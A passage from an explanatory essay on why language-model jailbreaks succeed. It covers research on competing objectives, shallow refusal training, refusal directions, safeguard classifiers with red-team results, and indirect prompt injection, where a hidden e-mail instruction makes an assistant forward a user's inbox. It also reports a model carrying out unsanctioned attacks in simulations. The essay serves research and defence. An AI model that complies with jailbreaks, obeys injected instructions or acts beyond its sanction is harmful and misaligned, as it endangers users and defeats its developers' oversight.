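Unlike a hallucination, a jailbreak happens because somebody works to make the model fail, which is the main reason for calling it a security problem. Whether it is also an alignment problem depends largely on why refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, fails.

### Why refusal training gives way

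*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use. The first is *competing objectives*. Training pushes a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict by writing a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable. The model then sometimes complies. The InstructGPT training method contains this conflict, because it penalises the model for drifting from its earlier version while teaching it to behave differently. Wei and colleagues therefore blamed the training objective, which more data or a bigger model would not change.

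The second explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand a request in a form that refusal training never covered and answer it competently when it would normally refuse.

To test these ideas, they tried about 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When they asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. The best single attack got on-topic answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. On 317 other requests, which they had not used to design the attacks, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, and both models are long out of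 date, so the results matter now mainly for what they suggest about causes.

One result directly supports the competing-objectives explanation. Wei and colleagues rewrote two of their attacks so that the instructions no longer discouraged the model from refusing. On GPT-4, the success rate of one fell from 22% to 6%, and that of the other fell from 25% to zero.

Training a model against one kind of jailbreak did not protect it against others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it. It even refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing, but other kinds of attack still worked.

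Greater capability helped models resist some attacks but made others possible. Role-play attacks worked less well on GPT-4 than on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 answered about a third of a set of unusually presented requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read.

Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims new support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can withstand individually. However, a combined attack may also work by adding competing demands, so this result doesn't clearly distinguish between the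 two mechanisms.

Under the tests from the games research, both mechanisms look like failures of goals, though neither requires the model to have a harmful goal. In mismatched generalisation, as in CoinRun, the system's skill carries over to the new situation but the intended aim does not. Competing objectives are closer to goal misspecification, because the conflict is in what the developer chose to reward.

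### The inner misalignment argument

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that jailbreaks are a case of goal misgeneralisation, which it also calls inner misalignment. The post leaves out borderline requests and considers only blatant ones, such as a user who wants help to hack a hospital. Its argument has four premises:

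1. The rule is simple: don't help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm.
2. The training signal is clear, because no contractor marks instructions for making a nerve agent as a good answer.
3. The model knows that the request is wrong. It has read much of the internet, and apparently it still recognises the harm while jailbroken.
4. It complies anyway, after cheap tricks that would not fool a person who understood the rule.

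The post concludes that the model learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals only in familiar cases. It uses this conclusion to argue against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values easily because their training text is full of them. If that view were right, this rule should be one of the easiest to teach, and developers have had years and strong commercial reasons to teach it.

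The first premise is true of the rule's wording, but applying the rule is harder. Whether harm is foreseeable depends on who is asking and why, and the model has only the user's word for that. Choosing blatant requests removes much of the difficulty, but an attacker can still use a story to make a blatant request look less so.

The second premise is right about individual ratings but doubtful about training as a whole. Developers also reward models for following instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and penalise them for refusing harmless ones. If competing objectives explain a jailbreak, the training signal was mixed, and the objective the developer set is partly at fault. The jailbreak is still an alignment failure, but it does not show that a model given a clear signal would have learned the wrong goal.

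The evidence for the third premise is thin. A model may have read enough to know better without recognising this request as harmful when it answered. Researchers could help settle this by training a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then checking whether it still classifies a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. If it does, the model had the information and complied anyway. If it no longer does, the jailbreak changed how the model classified the request, which looks more like a mistake.

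### Deceived, or badly motivated?

Commenters on the post mostly disputed that complying with a jailbreak shows a model has bad aims. One compared a jailbroken model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who is tricked into destroying a planet that he thinks is a simulation. The commenter argued that decent people can be fooled into terrible acts, so fooling a model doesn't show that it has no moral system. Another replied that, unlike the boy, who was deceived, a jailbroken model knows that the request is wrong, so it is more like someone who agrees to commit murder after being persuaded, and we would call that person unethical.

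A third commenter replied that many jailbreaks do work by making the model believe something false. The user invents circumstances in which answering would be kind and would do no further harm. If the story were true, answering would be right, so the model is gullible but its values are sound. He added that such a story could only work on a model that had absorbed some moral system, because a model without one would have no reason to respond. This is some evidence of moral understanding, though a model that had only learned that people in stories give way to sad appeals would respond the same way.

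By the motive test, a model deceived by a user's story fails through lack of competence, like the assistant who bought apples. The elicitation test is stricter. If we ask the same model in a fresh conversation whether the story is plausible, and it answers that the story is almost certainly invented, then it had what it needed to refuse. If it could also tell that its developer wanted a refusal, its compliance counts as misaligned under the Codex definition.

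The same commenter also objected to asking whether a language model is aligned. In his view, alignment belongs to an agent with preferences, and a language model can simulate many agents, so asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. Some jailbreaks leave the helpful, honest and harmless assistant unchanged and get the model to simulate a different character, which then answers.

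The post's author accepted that it makes more sense to talk about the alignment of characters, but replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Alignment by default would have to mean both that developers can easily train an aligned character and that they can easily make it dominant, even when users try to dislodge it. The author took jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that the second was false.

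That concession settles most of the practical question. Even if the assistant has good values, the developer wanted it to answer every time, and the training didn't achieve that if users can get a different character to answer instead. But the argument changes the diagnosis, because a developer who accepts it would work on keeping the assistant in place and leave its values alone.

The post argues that the tricks that work on models are too crude to compare with the cons, fast talk and emotional blackmail that people fall for. That difference might shrink as models become harder to fool, and the third commenter expected a superintelligence to see through today's stories. But the results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that this would help with only some jailbreaks, because a model that understands people better also better understands requests that its refusal training never covered.

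The verdict therefore depends on what kind of jailbreak is at issue:

| What the attacker relies on | What goes wrong in the model | Verdict by the motive test |
|---|---|---|
| A false story about the user's circumstances | It accepts the story and judges sensibly from there | Competence, unless it recognised the story as false |
| A change of character | The assistant no longer determines the answer | Aligned assistant, unaligned system |
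| A form of request that refusal training missed | It understands the request but doesn't apply the rule | Alignment, if it learned a narrower rule than the intended one |
| Instructions that conflict with refusing | It gives the instruction more weight than the rule | Alignment, if it recognised the harm |
| Text that means nothing to a person | Unclear | None until someone knows what the text does inside the model |

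The commenters also disagreed about which kinds of jailbreak are common. One thought most use strings that look like gibberish. The commenter who defended the gullible model replied that such strings usually come from automated search, while people who write jailbreaks by hand prefer tactics a reader can follow. He pointed out that collections of real jailbreaks could settle the question, but nobody in the exchange had counted how many were of each kind.

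### What the impossibility theorem proves

The strongest claim in the exchange was that jailbreaks are mathematically unavoidable. It relied on a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The commenter wrote that if a model has a nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will raise that probability arbitrarily close to 1, but he retracted this after rereading the paper.

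The theorem concerns average behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some quality, such as politeness. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt. They make two main assumptions. The average score of text from the bad source never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two sources also stay distinguishable, so that each sentence of text from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of how much likelier P₋ makes it. The theorem then states that for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

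(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. Before the prompt, the odds on the bad source are α to 1 − α. Each sentence typical of that source multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, so enough of them will overcome any starting odds above zero. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour rarer adds little protection.

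In experiments on LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 30, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bound is (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about seven sentences. A log 1/α of 30 means the bad source starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion, and making it a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences to the bound.

The guarantee is weaker than the retracted version in several ways:

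- It covers the average score of the next sentence. If the bad source is only mildly rude on average, the theorem promises mild rudeness and no more.
- It needs a source that stays bad whatever the prompt, and having some small chance of giving one dangerous answer doesn't establish that such a source exists.
- It applies to a model whose weights are fixed and which works alone. A product that also limits the length of prompts, or screens them, falls outside it.
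- It shows that a suitable prompt exists without showing that an attacker can find it cheaply.

On the last point, another commenter observed that the right password also defeats cryptography, which works because finding that password takes too much computation. Wolf and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable, sampled text from it, and used that text to prompt the ordinary chat version, which became disagreeable after a few sentences. However, being disagreeable is much milder than helping with a weapon.

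They also estimated β to be about five times larger for the chat model than for the pre-trained one. They conjectured from this that training from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, no amount of training that only reduces bad behaviour will stop a determined attacker, so the developer needs either to remove the behaviour completely or to add a defence outside the model. A security engineer would probably have assumed this from the start. But Wolf and colleagues call it a limitation of *alignment* because they use the word broadly, to mean behaviour that scores well on average. The theorem doesn't address what the model is trying to do, so it can't settle whether a jailbroken model is misaligned in the narrow sense.

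### A jailbreak as a method of control

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose drew the opposite conclusion from jailbreaks in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". A developer trains a model to behave one way and a user writes a prompt to make it behave another way, so in both cases a person is controlling the model.

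The best-known response is Byrnes's (2023) *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He mainly objected that Pope and Belrose draw on properties of language models, while future systems may work differently. For example, language models don't change their weights while they think, but he expected powerful future systems to learn continuously. Byrnes doesn't discuss jailbreaks, but this difference is relevant to them, because a jailbreak of a chatbot with fixed weights affects one conversation, while the effects on a system that keeps learning could last. Belrose denied that her and Pope's arguments depended on AI resembling a language model. She thought they would hold wherever developers can directly optimise a system's internal workings.

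Sam Marks responded to the sentence about jailbreaks in a comment on Byrnes's post. A developer wants a model that never writes racist text, whatever the input, but finding an input that produces some takes little effort. Marks argued that the developer has therefore failed at alignment, though he granted that the attacker has succeeded at it. He thought that part of the cause was a drive to write plausible web text, left over from pre-training, and that removing such drives was part of alignment.

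A commenter called Noosphere89 defended Pope and Belrose by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so the examples show people keeping control of AI. This is a fair reply to the claim that jailbreaks show AI escaping all human direction. The reply is less clear-cut when models help write the attacks. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 help attack itself, although they were still the ones who wanted it done.

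Marks and Noosphere89 agree about the facts but disagree about whose wishes count. Marks judges the model by what its developer wanted, while Noosphere89 asks only whether some human is directing it. Pope and Belrose also distinguish control from alignment. In the opening of their essay, quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they describe alignment as instilling our values in an AI and present it as a second line of argument, in case control turns out to be harder than they think. They use their remark about jailbreaks to defend the claim about control. The remark gives no reason to think that the developer's values took hold, and a model that obeys whoever prompts it most cleverly is poor evidence that they did.

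### Software security or content moderation?

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued that the alarm about jailbreaks rested on a wrong idea of what alignment training is for. They thought the training's great success was to stop chatbots from producing offensive text for users who hadn't asked for it, a problem that had kept earlier models from becoming consumer products. They argued that someone who deliberately tricks a chatbot into insulting him can't reasonably blame the developer.

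They grouped the people who might misuse a model by their resources. A government can train its own model. A fraudster with a small budget can pay someone to retrain an open model until it no longer refuses, and research at the time suggested that this was possible for closed models too. Refusal training does nothing against either of them. The third group is ordinary users who occasionally do harm, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate. Refusal training is useful against this group, as are other defences a company can build into a product, such as searching its logs for known attacks and blocking the accounts responsible.

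Narayanan and colleagues thought software security, where a single failure can do severe and irreversible damage, was the right comparison for jailbreaks of assistants with access to e-mail and documents, because prompt injection can lead to the theft of personal data. For a plain chatbot that produces objectionable text, they preferred a comparison with content moderation on social media, where each failure usually does little harm, nobody expects perfection, and moderators clean up afterwards. They thought refusal training already did better than such moderation, because a model can sometimes recognise a harmful use that its developer never considered.

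The comparison with content moderation assumed that chatbots could do little harm, and they warned that it might stop fitting as AI systems gained autonomy and did more consequential work. Social networks don't shut down their moderation systems because one bad post gets through, but in 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

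Their essay is most persuasive as an argument about remedies. It gives good reasons not to rely on refusal training against capable attackers, but it doesn't examine why jailbreaks succeed, so it doesn't answer the inner misalignment argument. In a note, they argue that well-resourced people will use AI to do harm before any AI system with dangerous aims of its own can, so the world must prepare for those people first, and it hardly matters whether alignment training would restrain a rogue system. This assumes that the defences against malicious people would also work against a rogue system inside the developer's own network, which they don't show.

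### How far the security comparison goes

Researchers already handle jailbreaks partly the way security specialists handle software flaws. Wei and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing and left out the exact text of their strongest attacks. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares refusal training to the long contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and argues that developers patch the specific attack they have seen but leave many similar ones open, as Anthropic apparently did with role play.

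Programmers can usually trace an ordinary software flaw to particular lines of code, correct them, and check that the correction holds, but a developer who retrains a model on examples of a jailbreak can't point to what was wrong or easily tell how far the correction extends. Wei and colleagues also distinguished jailbreaks from the inputs that researchers use to make image or text classifiers err. Those inputs cause mistakes, while a jailbreak brings out an ability the model really has, so the answer is often competent. They therefore argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler screening program can't flag a request it can't interpret.

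By the adversary test, jailbreaks are purely a security problem only if models follow their rules whenever nobody is attacking them. Wei and colleagues agree that refusal training makes bad behaviour less likely in normal use. But if mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, models are vulnerable on any input that refusal training covered poorly, and some people will send such inputs innocently. Someone who writes in an unusual way and asks a dangerous question in a bad moment could get an answer that the model would have refused to give most other users. Since this person isn't attacking the model, a security team looking for attackers would have no reason to notice them.

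## From trained refusals to separate classifiers

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on example refusals and then rewarding it for declining harmful requests, much the same method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They hope that a model trained on thousands of forbidden requests will recognise others, as The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* explains. Studies suggest that much of what models learn from this training is how to begin a reply.

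### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with and without safety training. The trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then started the base models' responses with the opening words of a refusal and let the models, which had no safety training, continue. Without this opening, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the base Gemma to 85.4%. The opening cut these rates to between 1% and 16%, depending on its wording. Base models have learned from internet text that help rarely follows an apology for not helping.

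To find out how far into a reply the training reached, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models one token at a time, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

D = Σ_w *p*(*w*) · log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the trained model gives to the next token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. If only two tokens are possible, and the base model gives the refusing one 5% while the trained model gives it 95%, D is about 2.6. Where the two models agree, D is 0. In harmful answers, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful reply was under way, the trained model predicted the rest much as the base model would. When the researchers started the reply with harmful text, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that text got longer.

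They called this *shallow safety alignment* and traced it to both stages of training. In the imitation stage, nobody writes an example that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In the reward stage, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the harmful part, so the reward never corrects what it would do there. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, which was also part of the InstructGPT recipe, favours small changes, and changing the first few words is an efficient way to change the whole reply.

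Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues retrained the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The retraining changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of its answers.

They could partly repair the problem by training on examples that start with a harmful answer and turn back to a refusal, which often made the model more robust. So refusal training need not be shallow. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. It cited Qi and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence about the largest commercial models. It proposed keeping the early intervention but having the model assess the request and record a decision before it replies.

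### One control for refusing

Refusal also looks simple inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a refusal direction, found in the same way as a truth direction but by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The chat models tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this direction from their activations. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests.

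Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this account incomplete. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, some harmful and others too vague to answer or beyond what a model can do. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests it had declined for reasons other than safety.

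Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information. A developer who uses this control to make a model safer will therefore also annoy users whose harmless requests are refused.

Models may be better at recognising harm than at refusing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal separating harmful from harmless exchanges gets clearer as a reply goes on, even where refusal is shallow. That supports the argument that some jailbroken models comply despite recognising the harm.

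### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares refusal training to adding security to a finished system, as engineers had to do for internet routing. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or replies, is also added late, but screening is its only task. It doesn't have to be helpful, so it has no conflict between helpfulness and safety for an attacker to exploit. The developer can also replace it without retraining the chatbot.

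Anthropic's version is the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built it in five steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted content. In the chemical-weapons example, buying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. Have a model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies to them.
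3. Vary this synthetic data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. Add machine-written attacks and a large pool of harmless text.
4. Train one classifier to screen the user's input and another to score the chatbot's output as it appears. At each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful.
5. Set the score above which the system blocks the input or stops the reply. A lower threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more innocent people.

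A classifier trained only on what to block tends to block everything on the same subject, so the list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with *universal* jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at many steps. If he has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, he gets all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time, assuming the steps are independent, which the researchers admit is a simplification.

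### The red-teaming

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a competition through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. The participants knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

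None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. The most successful attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through length. One report that seemed to succeed completely had exploited a deployment fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

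The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

Afterwards the researchers ran a random tenth of the competition's prompts against different versions of the system:

| Version | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | about 16% |
| The same with refusal training | about 14% |
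| With refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training contributed two percentage points. That understates its value to the public, because all these prompts came from people trying to beat the whole system, and many had changed the question's meaning so much that even the helpful-only model gave nothing useful. Against determined attackers, though, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

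A later version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons was practical to deploy. It blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on chemistry questions. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The competitors had attacked only the prototype, so the 95% figure doesn't show how well the later version resists inventive people.

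### The 2026 version and its rivals

Further testing showed that when questions and answers were screened separately, attackers could spread the harmful meaning across both so that neither looked bad alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier* that scores the reply together with the question. It allowed about half as many serious breaches per attempt but cost 50% more to run.

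They reduced the compute needed by screening in two stages. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange using activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute. It passes the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than alone.

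| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found one serious breach, meaning an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

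Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but one breach in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to rank the newer designs. They also contrast its flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but in their own comparison the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't come from the new architecture. The cost saving is clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot, the new one adds less than 1%.

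OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology. A fast first model checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second model that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a subject. Google publishes a small filter model, ShieldGemma, that other developers can add to their products. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reports that ShieldGemma let through 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and Meta's Llama Guard let through 34%. Both are small, free models with no second stage behind them, so we can't infer much from this result about the protections on Google's own chatbot.

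In the same ICLR paper, Ball and colleagues proved that, if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, then for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem covers only specially constructed models, and filters without access to the model's weights or activations, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's probe. But it supports Wei and colleagues' warning against guarding a capable model with a much simpler filter.

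### What a tenth of a percent costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them would block 10,000. The prototype, with a rate of 44%, would block 4.4 million, and the 2026 system, with a rate of 0.05%, would block 5,000.

If the day's traffic also includes 100 real attempts to get help with a weapon and the classifier catches 95 of them, it blocks 10,095 requests in total. Fewer than one in a hundred of those are real attempts. A developer who banned every blocked user would ban about 105 innocent people for each attacker. For half the blocked requests to be real attempts, the classifier could block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

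This arithmetic explains the two stages. The probe can send 5.5% of traffic, about 550,000 exchanges a day in this example, for a second check because users don't notice it. The arithmetic also explains why developers keep these classifiers to narrow subjects. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but many have one to ask how to test a network for weaknesses, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers there would also block security professionals.

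### How long experts take to get through

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, but the effort required changed. In a comparison of two leading models released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get requests for help with biological misuse past one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours and a newly invented attack to get them past the other's.

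| When | Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | AISI | Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | AISI | Biological misuse compared with other harmful content | 5 hours against 10 minutes |
| February 2026 | AISI | The best-defended systems | An automated method produced universal jailbreaks |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5, malicious hacking | A universal jailbreak worked on every test request from OpenAI |
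| July 2026 | FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 |

The December comparison comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Davies (2025), who also said that models with openly released weights were about 15 times easier to break. AISI announced the automated method on 17 February, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 finding. The July figures come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, a research organisation that estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far more cheaply, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the best and worst of the four models it tested.

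Hours and dollars measure different things, and the testers, subjects and models changed from row to row, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The $14,000 figure also reflects only how far FAR.AI searched. The safer conclusion is that some companies have made one or two kinds of misuse much harder while leaving others easy. AISI found that even well-defended systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

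### Does the model's own behaviour still matter?

Many engineers take these results to mean that safety is now a property of the whole system, and that how the chatbot itself would respond matters less for this kind of harm. The table of Sharma's four versions supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues also relied on it when they compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models. They thought the comparison was fair because the classifier mainly determines how robust the system is. AISI reached a similar conclusion from a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences. Anthropic relies on this in practice, and returned Fable 5 to service after changing a classifier.

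The objection is that a filter doesn't change the model's dispositions. A model that would help anybody with anything could sit behind the same classifiers and probably score nearly as well against determined attackers. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore evidence about the classifiers, and developers are wrong to report it as progress on alignment.

Both points are sound, and they conflict only if "safe" and "aligned" mean the same thing. The engineers are right about a company that hosts its own model and wants to keep novices from making nerve agents. But that kind of misuse is a small part of what a chatbot can do wrong. Outside the subjects on the list, the model's own refusals are often the main protection, and those refusals are shallow. Anyone who obtains the weights can switch off the classifiers, and AISI notes that they can cheaply remove the trained refusals as well.

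Filters built to catch malicious users also miss harm that no user asks for. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that other organisations depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a constitution could also cover misbehaviour by the model itself. That would be harder than stopping a jailbreak, because the attacker would be the model, which is more capable than the classifier and writes the text that the classifier has to judge.

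The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system gives some evidence about the chatbot. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe using Claude Sonnet 4's activations let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of cases, nearly as few as a separate classifier. Much of the information needed to refuse was therefore already inside the model, which is part of what the elicitation test requires. However, the probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may partly be detecting a conversation's subject rather than its harmfulness.

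## Prompt injection and the ranking of instructions

Safeguard classifiers are mostly designed to detect users who want something harmful. In prompt injection, the user wants something ordinary, and the harm comes from text that somebody else wrote. Anna, the user with the hijacked e-mail assistant, asks for a summary of her new messages. The model requests its mail-reading tool, and an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the messages to the model's input. That input now includes the stranger's hidden instruction to forward her inbox, and the model also has a tool for sending mail, so it forwards the inbox.

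Unlike a jailbreak, which gives the user what he wanted, this attack harms the user, Anna, because the model obeyed someone with no right to give it orders. The model broke no rule about content, since forwarding mail is part of its job and Anna might ask for it herself. Refusal training therefore helps little, because it teaches a model which requests are harmful, and this one is harmful only because of who made it.

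Some researchers, including Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, also apply the term to attacks in which the user types instructions meant to override the developer's, which they call *direct* prompt injection. The stranger's e-mail is *indirect* prompt injection, the only kind in which the user is normally the victim.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type SQL, the database's own language, and make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database cannot run the text as a command, whatever it contains.

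David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that web security specialists often assumed the problems were alike. A language model takes in the developer's rules, Anna's request and the stranger's message as one sequence and predicts the next token. Developers mark where each message begins and who sent it, but the marks are only more input, and nothing forces the model to follow them. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

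He preferred to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable". He advised developers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use all its tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. He thought that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

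The argument shows that a model isn't guaranteed to tell an order from a piece of text, but it could still learn the difference. Nothing in the design of a language model separates true statements from false ones either, yet researchers using probes have found that models represent that difference fairly well. A learned distinction will hold most of the time, which may be enough for an assistant that only writes summaries, but not for one that can make payments.

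### Teaching a model whom to obey

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with an administrator's powers. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers proposed doing the same for instructions. In their ranking, the system message, where a developer writes the rules for an application, comes first, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tools, such as web pages.

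The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the aims of the higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell him a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues call the first request aligned and the second misaligned. They also call an instruction misaligned if it is merely off topic, such as a request that the same chatbot explain a physics equation.

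They made the training examples mostly by machine:

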